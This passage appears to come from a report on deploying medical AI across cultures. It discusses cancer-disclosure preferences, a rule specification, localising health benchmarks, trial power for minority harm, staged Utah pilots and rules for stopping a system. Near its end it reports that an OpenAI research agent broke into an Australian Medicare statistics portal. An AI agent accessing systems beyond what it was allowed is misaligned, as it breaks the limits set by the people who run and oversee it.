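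The philosopher Ruiping Fan argued in 1997 that East Asian ethics gives the family as a whole the authority to make medical decisions, because one member's illness concerns them all. On this view, relatives hear the bad news and make the hard choices to spare the sick person that burden. Blackhall, Murphy and colleagues (1995) warn in *Ethnicity and Attitudes Toward Patient Autonomy* that insisting on autonomy when it conflicts with a patient's deepest values may be another version of "doctor knows best".

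But a devoted family may not choose what the patient would. *A Discourse of Relationships in Bioethics* (1998) describes an interview with a 79-year-old Korean American, intended to explain why Korean Americans in a survey tended to oppose life-sustaining technology for themselves but approve of it in general. The interview suggested that relatives are expected to shield a patient from the diagnosis and do everything to keep the patient alive. A dutiful son might therefore request treatment for his mother that both of them would refuse for themselves.

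The three views agree in many cases, because a patient can choose to let her family decide. CancerNetwork calls this "voluntary diminished autonomy". Some patients would rather follow a doctor's recommendation. One woman in *Barriers of and strategies for shared decision‐making implementation*, a study of advanced breast cancer in an Asian country, was puzzled when her doctor asked her to choose. She thought the doctor should recommend the best treatment. A system that respects her autonomy has to let her leave the choice to her doctor.

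Fan disagrees with defenders of individual or relational autonomy about cases where a patient wants to know the truth and her family wants to keep it from her. Fan holds that the family has authority whether or not she granted it, whereas they hold that its authority depends on her having granted it.

### A son asks the system not to tell his mother

Suppose Josephine is waiting for her biopsy result, and her son writes to the system to ask it not to tell her if it is cancer. He says she would give up.

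A designer might look for guidance in the survey by Blackhall and colleagues, who interviewed 800 people aged 65 and over at senior centres in Los Angeles County, 200 from each of four ethnic groups. Only 47% of Korean Americans thought a doctor should tell a patient about cancer that had spread, compared with 65% of Mexican Americans, 87% of European Americans and 88% of African Americans. Most Korean Americans (57%) also thought the family should make decisions about life support.

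The researchers did not expect their figures to predict any one person's attitude, and they advised doctors to ask each patient. The questions were about "a patient", not the person answering. Korean Americans were almost evenly split, and their opinions varied with age. Of those aged 81 or over, 25% favoured telling the patient, compared with 52% of younger respondents.

Newer studies mostly find more support for telling patients. In *Preferences for disclosure of information about serious illness*, 23 of 26 older Korean Americans in New York, a small group of volunteers, said doctors should tell patients they have cancer. But a review, *End-of-life care among Koreans in critical care and community-dwelling Korean Americans*, finds that many older Korean Americans prefer indirect conversations about dying. In *The Attitudes of Cancer Patients and Their Families Toward the Disclosure*, 96%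 of cancer patients and 77% of relatives in South Korea thought patients should know if their illness was terminal.

Patients and relatives disagree much more in some other places. In *To Tell or Not to Tell*, Ghoshal, Salins and colleagues (2019) surveyed 250 patients and 250 family caregivers at a cancer hospital in India. They found that 81% of patients but only 34% of caregivers supported full disclosure of the illness's name. *Family Disclosure of a Cancer Diagnosis to Patients* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier review that pooled studies from China and found that about 90% of cancer patients wanted to know their diagnosis, but about half of families concealed it.

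The table uses these figures to roughly compare four rules a system might follow. It shows how many patients in every 100 would get the opposite of what they want, treating each survey answer as the patient's own wish. "Follow the group" means giving everyone what the majority in that survey favoured. "Ask first" means asking each patient, and the calculation assumes, purely for illustration, that 10% give an answer that does not match their real wish.

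| Survey | Want the patient told | Always tell | Follow the group | Do as the family asks | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older Korean Americans, Los Angeles | 47 | 53 | 47 | Not known | 10 |
| Cancer patients, India | 81 | 19 | 19 | At least 47 | 10 |
| Cancer patients, China | 90 | 10 | 10 | At least 40 | 10 |
| Cancer patients, South Korea | 96 | 4 | 4 | At least 19 | 10 |

The family column gives a minimum because the surveys do not show which patients belong to which families. In India, even if all 34 willing families in every 100 had a relative who wanted to know, another 47 patients who wanted to know would not be told. The true number is probably higher.

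Asking patients what they want is better than a fixed rule only if the share of mistaken answers is smaller than the minority whose wishes the rule would go against. In South Korea that minority is 4%, so telling everyone would go against fewer patients' wishes than asking carelessly. Asking on two separate occasions would reduce mistakes. If each answer has an independent 10% chance of being mistaken, 1% of patients would give the wrong answer both times, and a health worker could talk to the 18% whose answers conflict. The real gain would be smaller, because a frightened patient may well give the same mistaken answer twice.

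Relying on a group's reputation gives the worst results. If a designer read the Los Angeles survey, concluded that Koreans do not want patients told, and applied that conclusion in South Korea, the designer would go against the wishes of 96 in 100 patients.

The son's fear still deserves an answer. Hu and colleagues interviewed 41 relatives of Chinese cancer patients, and many had thought hard about how the patient would cope. Some hid their own distress, or waited until surgery had gone well before gradually telling the truth. A son may know that his mother has been depressed since her husband died, which is a good reason to choose carefully when to tell her.

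It is less clear that hiding the diagnosis protects her. *Experiences and attitudes of patients with terminal cancer and their family caregivers* (Yun, Kwon and colleagues, 2010) found that South Korean patients who had been told they were dying reported less distress and a better quality of life than those who had guessed as they got worse. Patients who guessed may have been sicker to begin with, so this does not prove that being told helped. An Indian study, *"I want to live, but …" the desire to live*, found that patients who knew their cancer was advanced had no less desire to live. Ghoshal and colleagues also cite studies in which patients reported more pain and functioned less well after disclosure. The evidence is mixed, but it does not support a general rule of hiding the diagnosis.

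The system should tell the son that it asks all patients how they want to receive results, and that it will follow his mother's answer. It should not reveal whether she has had a test. It can offer to pass his concerns to the nurse and help him prepare to talk with his mother. *Use of a Decision Aid to Help Caregivers Discuss Terminal Disease Status* (Yun, Lee and colleagues, 2011) reports a randomised trial in which such help reduced caregivers' conflict about the decision over six months. If Josephine has already said that her son should hear everything and decide for her, the system can do as he asks, because that is her choice. But if she later asks whether she has cancer, it must not tell her that she doesn't.

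### Asking before the test

If the system asks a patient whether she wants bad news only after a biopsy finds cancer, the question reveals the diagnosis. Asking everyone before the test avoids this. Suppose five in every 100 women who have this biopsy have cancer. If the system asks all 100 beforehand, a woman who hears the question still has a 5% chance of having cancer.

Asking this early seems practical. Ghoshal and colleagues surveyed patients at the registration desk, before they met the doctor. But fewer than half of the patients they approached took part, and some families stopped patients from doing so. The system should therefore ask in private where it can, and ask about several things separately:

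1. Would she like to hear the result alone, hear it with someone, or have someone else hear it for her?
2. Does she want to know the name of the illness, what treatment involves, and how long she might live?
3. Does she want to decide about treatment herself, decide with her family, name someone to decide, or follow a clinician's recommendation?
4. Does she want to hear from a person or from the system?

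A patient may want to know her diagnosis but not her prognosis. In a Saudi study, Malli, Al-Jifree and colleagues (*Disclosure of gynecological cancer diagnosis*, 2026) found that 84% of a group of patients and relatives favoured telling a patient that she has cancer, but only 36% favoured telling her of a poor prognosis. Wanting to know also doesn't always mean wanting to decide. Miyata, Tachimori and colleagues (*Disclosure of cancer diagnosis and prognosis*, 2004) found in a survey of Tokyo voters that 66% of those who wanted to hear a diagnosis in full and without delay would still accept their family's decision about telling them.

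The way a result arrives can also reveal what it is. If good news comes by text message and a nurse delivers bad news in person, a patient who sees the nurse at her gate knows her biopsy result is bad. Good and bad results should therefore arrive in the same way. If Josephine wants her sister to hear first, the sister should get a call even when the test finds nothing.

Patients can change their minds, so the system should ask again how much they want to know before each important test or decision. Someone who does not want the name of her illness still needs to know how to take her medicines and which symptoms are dangerous. She or the person she has chosen also needs enough information to consent to treatment. If a result arrives before anyone has asked, a health worker should raise the subject gently, starting with what the patient already suspects.

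### Limits on deference

A system has good reason to defer to a patient about her own treatment, since she bears the consequences. That reason is much weaker when somebody else chooses for her and the harm would be serious or permanent.

Suppose a woman is bleeding heavily after giving birth and could die within hours. Her husband has the phone, and he refuses an ambulance because he does not want a man to examine her. The system should call for help without waiting for his agreement. If she can speak, it should ask her, and her consent is enough. If she cannot, clinicians should give emergency treatment unless they have good evidence that she herself refused it. The husband may have such evidence, so they should listen to him, but his objection does not count as her refusal.

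However, overruling the husband on a screen will not get his wife out of the house, because he may control the door, the money and the car. The system should keep talking to him, look for a female midwife, tell him how quickly his wife could die, and alert a nearby health worker. *Understanding the Influence of Culture on End-of-Life, Palliative, and Hospice Care* discusses *familismo* and *machismo* in the case of a young Latina with terminal cancer. These values can explain why male relatives take charge. Knowing this may help a health worker persuade them, but the values do not give these relatives the right to decide.

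Traditional remedies need a different approach, because many are harmless and some help. If an adult drinks a bitter tea alongside her tablets, the system need only check that the two are safe together. If she wants to replace her cancer treatment with the tea, the system should explain the risks, respect her decision, and keep the offer of treatment open. Scolding her would probably teach her to hide what she takes, making dangerous interactions harder to spot.

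Some Mexican families treat children's stomach trouble with *greta* and *azarcón*, powders that can consist mostly of lead, and the children have not chosen the remedy. The system should tell the parents to stop at once, arrange a blood test, and involve a clinician if they refuse. It should reserve this response for remedies with good evidence of serious harm. Otherwise, designers who merely find a practice strange could use child protection as a reason to suppress it.

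A father might ask whether his 15-year-old daughter is pregnant. He may be worried about her and able to help, or he may beat her or throw her out. The system usually can't tell which, and it can't take the information back once he knows. Whether or not she is pregnant, it should tell him that it does not discuss one person's care with another. It can then ask the girl in private whether she feels safe and which adult she trusts, and help her tell that person if she wants to.

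Her privacy has limits, because a pregnancy at 15 may be the result of abuse and some countries require health services to report it. The system should explain these limits before she says anything it might have to report. A trained person, ideally from outside her village, should decide what to do next.

### Are these protections universal?

A universalist argues that everyone is entitled to some protections. A woman who bleeds to death loses as much in one country as in another, and calling her husband's refusal of treatment a custom does not show that she accepts it. The people who suffer most under a custom often have the least say in describing it to outsiders.

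Relativists argue that moral standards come from particular ways of life and that there is no neutral way to rank them. Powerful countries have often presented their own habits as universal truths. In 1947 the American Anthropological Association warned that a declaration of human rights might express only the values of Western Europe and America.

The history of cancer disclosure supports part of the relativist's case. Blackhall and colleagues recount that in 1961 about 90% of American doctors did not tell patients they had cancer, and that by 1979 about 97% had a policy of telling them. A designer who wrote "always tell the patient" into a system as a timeless principle would be exporting a rule that American doctors had adopted only recently.

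But relativism gives poor guidance when members of a community disagree. If right and wrong depend on the group, someone has to say whether Josephine's group is her country, her church, her village or the women in it. Relativists often conclude that outsiders should never interfere with another society, but as the philosopher Bernard Williams pointed out in *Morality* (1972), that is a rule for everyone, which relativism can't support.

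The case for universal standards is strongest for a short list of protections against severe harm, deception and coercion, and much weaker for detailed rules about how to break bad news or who should be in the room. Asking patients first what they prefer fits this division fairly well, since they can choose or refuse a family-centred approach.

Asking the patient is not neutral, though, because it makes her the source of her family's authority. Fan would reject that, and some people will find the question itself disrespectful. But not asking is worse, because a woman who wants to know she is dying may never find out if her family decides against telling her. That is a greater harm than one unwelcome question to a woman who wants her family to decide.

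A protection also has to hold in every language. Samway, Takagi and colleagues gave 11 models the same scenarios in eight languages for *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026). Most endorsed limits on people's rights more readily in Chinese and Hindi than in English. The scenarios were about governments and were machine-translated, so the result may not carry over to medicine. A developer can check by having a tester pose as a relative and ask for a patient's secrets in each language the system supports.

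### A written specification

A specification tells the system what to aim at and what it may not do. The system's main goal should be to offer available treatments that clinicians consider reasonable, and to recommend the one that best fits what the patient wants. Suppose treatment in the capital gives a patient named Josephine a 65% chance of living five more years but makes her miss the planting season, while a shorter course near home gives her a 60% chance. A system that maximises survival will always choose the capital. A better system would ask how much higher her chances would have to be for her to accept missing the season. The capital adds five percentage points, so the system should recommend it if she says two, and recommend the course near home if she says ten.

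The rest of the specification can divide decisions according to who should make them.

| Type of rule | What it covers | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed protections | The system does not lie to patients about their health. It does not share their information with relatives or leaders unless they agree or the law requires it. Nobody else's objection can block a patient's emergency care. | The health ministry and an independent ethics committee, after public consultation |
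| Community-set defaults | Local words for illnesses, forms of address, whether the system suggests bringing a relative, and whether it discusses treatment or cost first | A panel of residents, once a year; any patient can opt out |
| Individual choices | What the patient hears, from whom and with whom; who decides; which treatment she has; what she would give up for it | The patient, at any time |
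| Decisions for a human | Suspected violence or pressure, a child at risk of serious harm, conflicting answers, and patients who cannot decide and have named nobody | A trained health worker, with a named replacement |

When rules conflict, fixed protections come first, then the patient's choices, then the community's defaults. A patient might say, "If it's cancer, tell me I'm fine." The system can't agree to lie, but it can offer to give all her results to her sister and not discuss them with the patient herself. A community may have the system suggest bringing a relative, but the system must drop the suggestion if the patient wants to come alone.

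The specification also needs a rule for when no human answers. The system should wait a set time, try the replacement, and then take the safest, most easily reversed step. For example, it can keep a girl's pregnancy private overnight and still tell someone in the morning if she agrees. It should not wait if a delay could kill someone.

The developer then has to check that the system follows these rules under pressure. *MedEthicEval* (Jin, Shi and colleagues, 2025) sorts questions about Chinese medical ethics into clear violations, dilemmas where one principle should take priority, and dilemmas with no obvious answer. A developer can use the first kind to test the fixed protections, and the third to test whether the system asks the patient or another person instead of choosing for itself. The six models in the study, all now old, were worst at spotting violations when the question emphasized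 the benefits of the unethical act. A worried son will argue the same way, so the tests should include kind, persuasive sons who are wrong about what their mothers want.

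## Testing the system by local standards and deciding when to stop it

After checking that the system follows its specification, a developer still has to test whether its medical advice is good in the place where people will use it. The usual first step is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a method for scoring the answers. The best-known benchmark for health chatbots is HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025.

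### How HealthBench scores an answer

HealthBench contains 5,000 conversations, each ending with a message from a user. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which describes a similar Chinese benchmark, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 scoring criteria for them, typically about 11 per conversation. Each criterion has a weight between −10 and +10. Positive weights reward things a good answer should include, and negative weights penalise errors and dangerous advice. An AI grader decides whether the answer meets each criterion, with no partial credit. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, give the formula:

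score = total weight of all criteria met ÷ total of the positive weights

Suppose a pregnant woman in Mumbai asks which fish she can eat. A chatbot recommends rohu, katla and pomfret, which are common in Indian markets, and tells her to cook them thoroughly. The table shows how this answer scores on two invented rubrics.

| Subject | Weight | US criterion | Points | Mumbai criterion | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
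| Fish to eat | +8 | Names low-mercury fish from American shops, such as cod | 0 | Names low-mercury fish from local markets, such as rohu | 8 |
| Fish to avoid | +7 | Lists king mackerel, swordfish and tilefish | 0 | Warns against shark and other high-mercury fish in local markets | 0 |
| Cooking | +5 | Says to cook fish thoroughly | 5 | Says to cook fish thoroughly | 5 |
| Danger | −10 | Recommends raw fish | 0 | Recommends raw fish | 0 |
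| Score | | | 5 ÷ 20 = 0.25 | | 13 ÷ 20 = 0.65 |

If a health ministry set the pass mark at 0.6, the answer would pass in Mumbai and fail in the United States. If the chatbot had also recommended raw fish, the Mumbai score would drop to 0.15. The local rubric still exposes a fault in the answer, which doesn't warn the woman about any fish.

### The Myna Bolo study

This example resembles a real case. The Myna Mahila Foundation, a Mumbai charity, developed Myna Bolo, a WhatsApp chatbot that answers questions about sexual and reproductive health for women in a poor community in the city. For *Beyond the Rubric* (2025), Dey and colleagues gave it 330 single-message questions from HealthBench, and it answered 244. Most of the other 86 mentioned places it had no information about, such as Egypt, or needed specialist knowledge, such as diagnosis codes.

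The 244 answers scored consistently low, although local health workers had rated several of them highly. Two reviewers read the answers to find out why. The table gives five of their seven examples, with a judgement on each.

| Question | Myna Bolo's answer | What the HealthBench criterion required | Likely cause of the low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can I breastfeed in public? | No Indian law forbids it, and a shawl gives privacy | Legal protection in the US | Local fact |
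| What does a contraceptive coil cost? | Free in government hospitals, or about 150–300 rupees from a medical store | US insurance cover, and prices of up to $1,300 or more | Local fact |
| Which fish can I eat when pregnant? | Rohu, katla, pomfret and others, well cooked | A list of high-mercury fish to avoid | Partly local fact, partly a gap in the answer |
| "heavy bleed 48 need red flags??" | Advice on bleeding for 48 hours | Advice on bleeding at age 48 | Unclear question |
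| I gave birth two weeks ago and cry every day. What can I take? | Turmeric milk, meditation and herbal tea, and a doctor if the feelings don't go away | Examples of prescription antidepressants | Possibly worse care |

The reviewers are right about the law and the prices, since American insurance rules are of no use to a woman in Mumbai. They are also right that many of HealthBench's criteria reward long answers, while the foundation's users, some of whom read with difficulty, prefer a few clear steps. The fish answer is harder to defend, because Indian fishmongers sell shark and surmai, a relative of the king mackerel on the American list. The chatbot's reading of "48" was reasonable for a service aimed at younger women, but it could have asked what the number meant.

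The new mother's case is the most worrying. She said she could not sleep well and did not know whether she could see a doctor. Dey and colleagues defend the chatbot's answer because the antidepressants need a prescription and they designed the chatbot not to suggest medication. That justifies not naming a drug. But low mood after a birth usually lifts within about two weeks, so hers may be turning into depression, which can endanger both her and the baby. A better answer would have asked whether she had thought of harming herself or the child, and told her how to get help that day, for example from India's free mental health line, Tele-MANAS. The answer may therefore have deserved its low score, even though the criterion was poor.

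Both reviewers were authors of the paper, and two of its authors work for the foundation that built the chatbot. They know the community well, but they had a reason to fault the benchmark. Seven chosen examples cannot show how many of the 244 low scores were unfair. In a stronger test, independent local clinicians and women from the community would rate a mix of answers from Myna Bolo, other chatbots and Indian doctors, without knowing who wrote which.

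### Adapting a rubric for Japan

In Japan, Hisada, Endo and colleagues measured the mismatch more systematically. For *Filling the clinical gaps in the benchmark* (2025), they had an AI model sort HealthBench by how well it fitted Japanese health care. The model judged 82% of the conversations directly usable, but only 39% of the rubrics. The questions people ask vary less between countries than the standards for a good answer.

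The researchers then adapted 79 of the conversations and their 1,022 criteria for JHealthBench-L. An AI model drafted the changes, a specialist accepted or rewrote them, and two other physicians checked the result. The specialists had to rewrite only 4.4% of the criteria from scratch, so a health ministry with a modest budget could probably do the same.

Across 18 models, the average score was 0.45 on the adapted benchmark and 0.42 on a plain translation, and the ranking of the models changed little. But many individual marks were wrong despite the similar averages. When the grader marked identical answers with both versions, its verdict changed on 17.7% of the criteria whose wording differed and 7.3% of those whose wording was the same. The 7.3% is the grader's ordinary inconsistency.

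One of the conversations, about chest pain, came from Brazil. Claude Opus 5.5 told the Japanese user to call 119, Japan's ambulance number. This answer scored 0.51 on the translated rubric, which required Brazilian emergency numbers, and 0.84 on the adapted one. A translated rubric could therefore be enough for a ministry that only wants to know which model is best, but not for one that wants to know whether a particular answer is safe.

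The physicians also found faults unrelated to Japan. More than a third of the problems they corrected during quality control came from the original HealthBench. One criterion took away eight points for good first aid, and one rubric both rewarded and penalised advice to stop the same medicine. Anyone who borrows a rubric should have local clinicians read every line.

Doctors wrote and checked all these criteria, but residents can add their own, as community members did for P&P Care. One such criterion might be whether the system asks a patient how she wants to hear a test result.

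### Questions from Rwandan health workers

A developer can also build a test from local questions. For *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (2026), Rutunda, Williams and colleagues trained 101 community health workers in four Rwandan districts to describe typical cases and ask for advice on them. The workers recorded 7,143 questions in Kinyarwanda, the national language. Nurses rejected 1,534 that were inaudible, badly structured or lacking information, which left 5,609.

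Five LLMs answered the questions, as did Rwandan general practitioners and nurses. Experts then scored the answers to 524 randomly chosen questions on 11 measures, including understanding of the local context, using a scale of 1 to 5. The best models, Gemini-2 and GPT-4o, averaged about 4.5. All five models outscored the clinicians, and Gemini-2 beat the general practitioners by an average of 0.83 points. When the researchers asked the questions in Kinyarwanda, one model gave unusable answers. The other four scored 0.15 points lower than in English but still outscored the clinicians.

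Part of this lead probably comes from length, because the experts seemed to favour the models' long, structured answers over the clinicians' short ones. The general practitioners scored 4.02 for avoiding irrelevant content but only 3.38 for including everything important. A health worker treating a feverish child might well prefer the shorter answer.

The questions were also tidier than real life. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) argues that researchers have tested these systems on selected cases, not on frightened patients who can only partly explain what is wrong. Many of the questions the Rwandan nurses rejected would make a good second test, because a safe system should notice missing information and ask for it. An autonomous system would also need a set of questions from patients, since the health workers had been trained to describe cases.

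### Should answers be the same in every language?

Suppose Josephine's neighbour asks a chatbot about a breast lump in the local language, and her niece asks the same question in English. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) describes two views on whether both should get the same answer.

Supporters of consistency argue that medical facts don't depend on the patient's language, so when a model's answers differ between languages, it's usually an error. In one study that Bui and colleagues cite, models rated depression as less severe when researchers asked in Chinese rather than English. Supporters of adaptation reply that good medicine varies between countries. American doctors assess the risk of broken bones with a tool that uses about ten facts about the patient, while doctors in German-speaking countries use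 one with more than 50.

Bui and colleagues asked 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States to choose between the two views, consistency and adaptation. At least 75% of the anthropologists in each country chose adaptation. Among medical professionals, 65% of the Germans chose consistency and 57% of the Americans chose adaptation. Researchers in language technology were also divided. The survey included nobody from a poor country, and no study has yet tested which approach serves patients better.

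Much of the disagreement disappears if the system adapts to the patient's location rather than her language. A question in Spanish might come from a doctor in Madrid or a health worker in rural Mexico, who have access to different drugs and clinics. A developer can check for this with pairs of questions. Two women in the same village who ask in different languages should be given the same dose, danger signs and nearest clinic, though the wording may differ. Two women in different countries who ask in the same language should get different answers wherever the guidelines or emergency numbers differ. The system may need to ask where the patient is.

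### What to compare the system with

An error rate means little without a comparison to other care. In a hypothetical district, 20% of people with a dangerous illness now get the right treatment in time. A chatbot would raise that to 60%, which is a huge improvement but still far below what the designers would accept for themselves. In their own city, 90% get the right treatment in time, and the authorities would never license a system that managed only 60%.

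Medical researchers had a similar argument in the 1990s. In 1994 an American trial showed that the drug zidovudine cut the transmission of HIV from mother to baby by about two-thirds. Researchers then tested shorter, cheaper courses in Africa and Asia, and many of these trials gave the comparison group a placebo. In 1997 Peter Lurie and Sidney Wolfe, of the American campaign group Public Citizen, called this unethical because an effective treatment already existed. Defenders answered that the women would otherwise have had no treatment, that their countries could not afford the full course, and that a placebo would show quickly whether the short course worked. In a trial in Thailand, the short course halved transmission.

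A ministry should compare the system with the care available now to decide whether patients would be better off with it next month, and with the designers' own standard to see how much further it has to improve. It should also ask what else the money could buy. If two more nurses would cost the same as the chatbot and raise the share of patients treated in time to 70%, the ministry should hire the nurses.

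The results of the comparison may also differ between clinics, depending on whether there is a nurse. A ministry should therefore approve the system for particular kinds of clinic, and write down the comparison it will use before it sees the results.

A common objection to judging the system against the care available now is that it creates two tiers of medicine. Basu warns that autonomous chatbots are most attractive where there are the fewest clinicians. Poor patients might deal mainly with an algorithm while richer ones still see a doctor.

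But refusing the chatbot does not give anyone a doctor. In the invented district, it would deprive 40 in every 100 seriously ill people of timely treatment. The objection also depends on clinicians giving better care, which the Rwandan scores put in doubt. If AI does become better than most doctors, rich patients will want it too, and the inequality will be that only some patients can also see a human clinician.

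This reply is convincing at launch but may become less so, because a ministry partly controls what care is available. If the ministry stops hiring nurses because it has the chatbot, care without the chatbot will get worse, and the chatbot will look better by comparison every year even if it doesn't improve. Basu recommends monitoring equity as an outcome in its own right. A ministry could publish the number of nurses in each district every year, keep using the original comparison, and set a date by which the system has to meet a higher standard.

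### Why harm to small groups goes unseen

Even a large trial can miss serious harm to a minority. Suppose a system harms 2% of patients under ordinary care and 3% of those who use it. The usual formula for the number of patients needed in each arm of a trial is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.02 and p₂ is 0.03. The value 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the increase if it is real. The trial then needs about 3,800 patients per arm. A trial that assigns whole clinics or clinicians needs more, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results.

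The randomised trial at Penda Health enrolled 9,691 patients. If each had joined an arm independently, that would be enough to detect a rise in harm from 2% to 3% among patients as a whole. But a minority that makes up 5% of them would have only about 485 members, or 242 per arm. At those rates, about five of them would come to harm in one arm and seven in the other. That difference could easily be random, so the trial would have only about a 10% chance of detecting the increase. Harm to the minority would have to rise from 2% to about 7% before the trial had 80% power. Detecting a rise to 3% with the same power would require 3,800 of them in each arm, and researchers would have to enrol more than 150,000 patients to get that many by ordinary recruitment.

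The overall result can improve while the minority suffers more harm. If the rate of harm falls from 2% to 1.8% for the majority but doubles to 4% for a minority that makes up 5% of the total, the average falls to 1.91%. People who saw only the average could conclude that the system was a success.

Benchmarks have the same weakness. Only 72 of the 5,609 Rwandan questions were about gender-based violence, so a random sample of 524 would contain about seven. That is far too few to show whether a model can safely advise a woman whose husband beats her.

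Researchers can do several things about this:

1. **Recruit more of the minority.** A trial can enrol them well above their share of the population, and several trials can use the same measures and pool their results.
2. **Measure something more common.** Wrong advice is more frequent than injury. Detecting a rise in wrong advice from 20% to 30% takes only about 290 people per arm. The drawback is that not all wrong advice does harm.
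3. **Test with matched cases.** A tester can give the system hundreds of pairs of invented patients who differ only in language, disability or village, and look for differences in the advice.
4. **Investigate individual harms.** A clinician can read the full record of every serious injury in the group, and interviewers can ask its members what went wrong. One clear case of a mistranslated dose is enough reason to fix the translation.

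Researchers should choose which groups to compare before they see the data. If they test 20 groups and the system harms none of them, there is about a 64% chance that at least one will show a "significant" difference. They should also report how much harm the trial could have missed, because finding no difference among speakers of a language may only mean that the trial included too few of them.

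### Releasing the system in stages

Tests before launch will miss rare harms, so a developer should start with few patients and close supervision. Utah's acne pilot, which the state approved in October 2026, works this way. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that Nolla Health's AI chooses from a short list of skin treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions after they are issued for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

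Utah's contract with the company, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), lasts 12 months. It bars the company from selling patients' data and from disclaiming liability for harm that the AI's outputs cause. Under the contract, the state does not endorse the technology, and the company may not imply otherwise in its advertising.

Suppose the physicians find no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n patients is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 100 patients without an error, the physicians can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3%. After 500, the limit is about 0.6%.

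These limits hold only if the physicians notice every error. If they notice only half, the limits double to about 6% and 1.2%. The limits also apply only to patients like those in the pilot, who live in Utah, have acne and pay for an online service, so they can't be used to predict how an AI would treat a farmer with cancer. The pilot also provides little evidence about pregnant patients, for whom some acne creams are unsafe. If ten of the 500 patients are pregnant and all ten get good prescriptions, the error rate in pregnancy could still be as high as 26%.

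Some pilots also set a score the system must reach before supervision loosens. Another company in Utah, Legion, uses a chatbot to renew some psychiatric prescriptions. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* reports that a clinician reviews the first 250 requests in advance, and the AI must agree with the clinician on more than 98% of them. It must then reach 99% over the next 1,000, which clinicians review afterwards.

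A fixed pass mark is harder to loosen than a general promise to be careful, but it is still a rough test. An AI that would disagree with clinicians 3% of the time in the long run has about a one in eight chance of passing the first stage by luck. Agreement with clinicians also doesn't show who is right, as with Watson for Oncology.

The final stage needs the most thought because errors can now reach many patients. Suppose an AI treats 1,000 people a week and makes mistakes with 1% of them. A physician who checks 20 random cases a week would need about 15 weeks for a 95% chance of seeing at least one mistake. By then, about 150 patients would have had bad advice. It would help to check more of the risky cases, such as children and pregnant women, and to give patients an easy way to report problems.

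Checking every answer is rarely affordable. The Rwandan researchers paid their experts $9.17 per assessment. Rutunda and colleagues estimate that even at a tenth of that price, checking one question per working day from each of Rwanda's roughly 60,000 community health workers would cost over $13 million a year. Checking a random sample of 1,000 answers a month at full price would cost about $110,000 a year, which a national programme could probably afford.

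A developer who moves the system to a new district, language or disease, or replaces the underlying model, should go back to the first stage. The second round can be shorter if the change is small, but a system that succeeded in Utah should still go through it in Rwanda.

### Who may stop the system

A developer has money and a reputation at stake, so it should not be the only one able to stop the system. The people who know most about the danger may also have no say. In January 2026 Utah let the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in an April letter that it had heard about the agreement only afterwards. It strongly recommended suspending the pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The state replied the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's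 *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), which notes that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter.

The state's page on the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reports no serious safety incidents in about three months of use. That is mildly reassuring, but how reassuring depends on the number of renewals and how hard anyone looked for harm. The state went on to approve more pilots, and ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) lists three new ones in October. The board and the state should have had this argument before the first patient used the system, whichever of them was right about the risk.

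A workable arrangement gives several people the power to stop the system and makes restarting it harder than stopping it. Any nurse should be able to switch it off in her own clinic without asking the developer. An independent safety board, with local clinicians, patients and a statistician, should be able to stop it across the district. Only the board should be able to restart it, and only after publishing its reasons.

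### What should trigger a stop

People under pressure find reasons to keep a system running, so the ministry and the developer should agree on the warning signs before launch. The table gives an invented set of rules for a district where the system handles 1,000 consultations a month.

| Sign | Who acts | What they stop, and how soon | Care in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|
| A death or serious injury that the advice may have caused | Any clinician | Advice on that kind of illness, at once | A nurse by phone, then the nearest clinic |
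| Six or more serious errors in a month | Safety board | All new consultations, the same day | Clinic visits, with extra staff and transport money |
| The system reveals a patient's secret to a relative or leader | Any clinic nurse or patient representative | Messages and shared access, at once | Results in person |
| Checks fall two weeks behind, or a tenth of patients are missing from follow-up | Safety board | Unsupervised use, within a week | The same system, with a clinician approving each step |
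| The supplier changes the model without notice or runs short of money | Health ministry | Unsupervised use, before the change takes effect | Clinicians with their own copy of the records |

The threshold of six errors a month is a compromise between false alarms and slow detection. Suppose the ministry has accepted an average of two serious errors a month, because care without the system is worse. If that rate doesn't change, six or more errors will still occur by chance in about 2% of months, which gives about an 18% chance of a false alarm in a year. If the true rate triples to six a month, there is a 55% chance of reaching the threshold in the first month and an 80% chance of reaching it within two. A threshold of five would catch the rise sooner, but the chance of a false alarm in a year would be nearly 50%.

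Stopping the system because of a false alarm can also kill people. If a system prevents ten deaths a month and causes one, a needless three-month stop leads to 27 more deaths. Most of the rules in the table therefore stop only part of the service. For example, if the system gets children's doses wrong, it can send children to a nurse and continue advising adults on malaria.

If the board can't tell which patients a fault affects, or if the system has hidden its errors, stopping part of the service is not enough. The board should stop all of it and accept the consequences.

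### How fast people hear about a fault

An incident in Australia shows how long a warning can take to arrive. On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The agent was not a medical AI, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from documents released to parliament.

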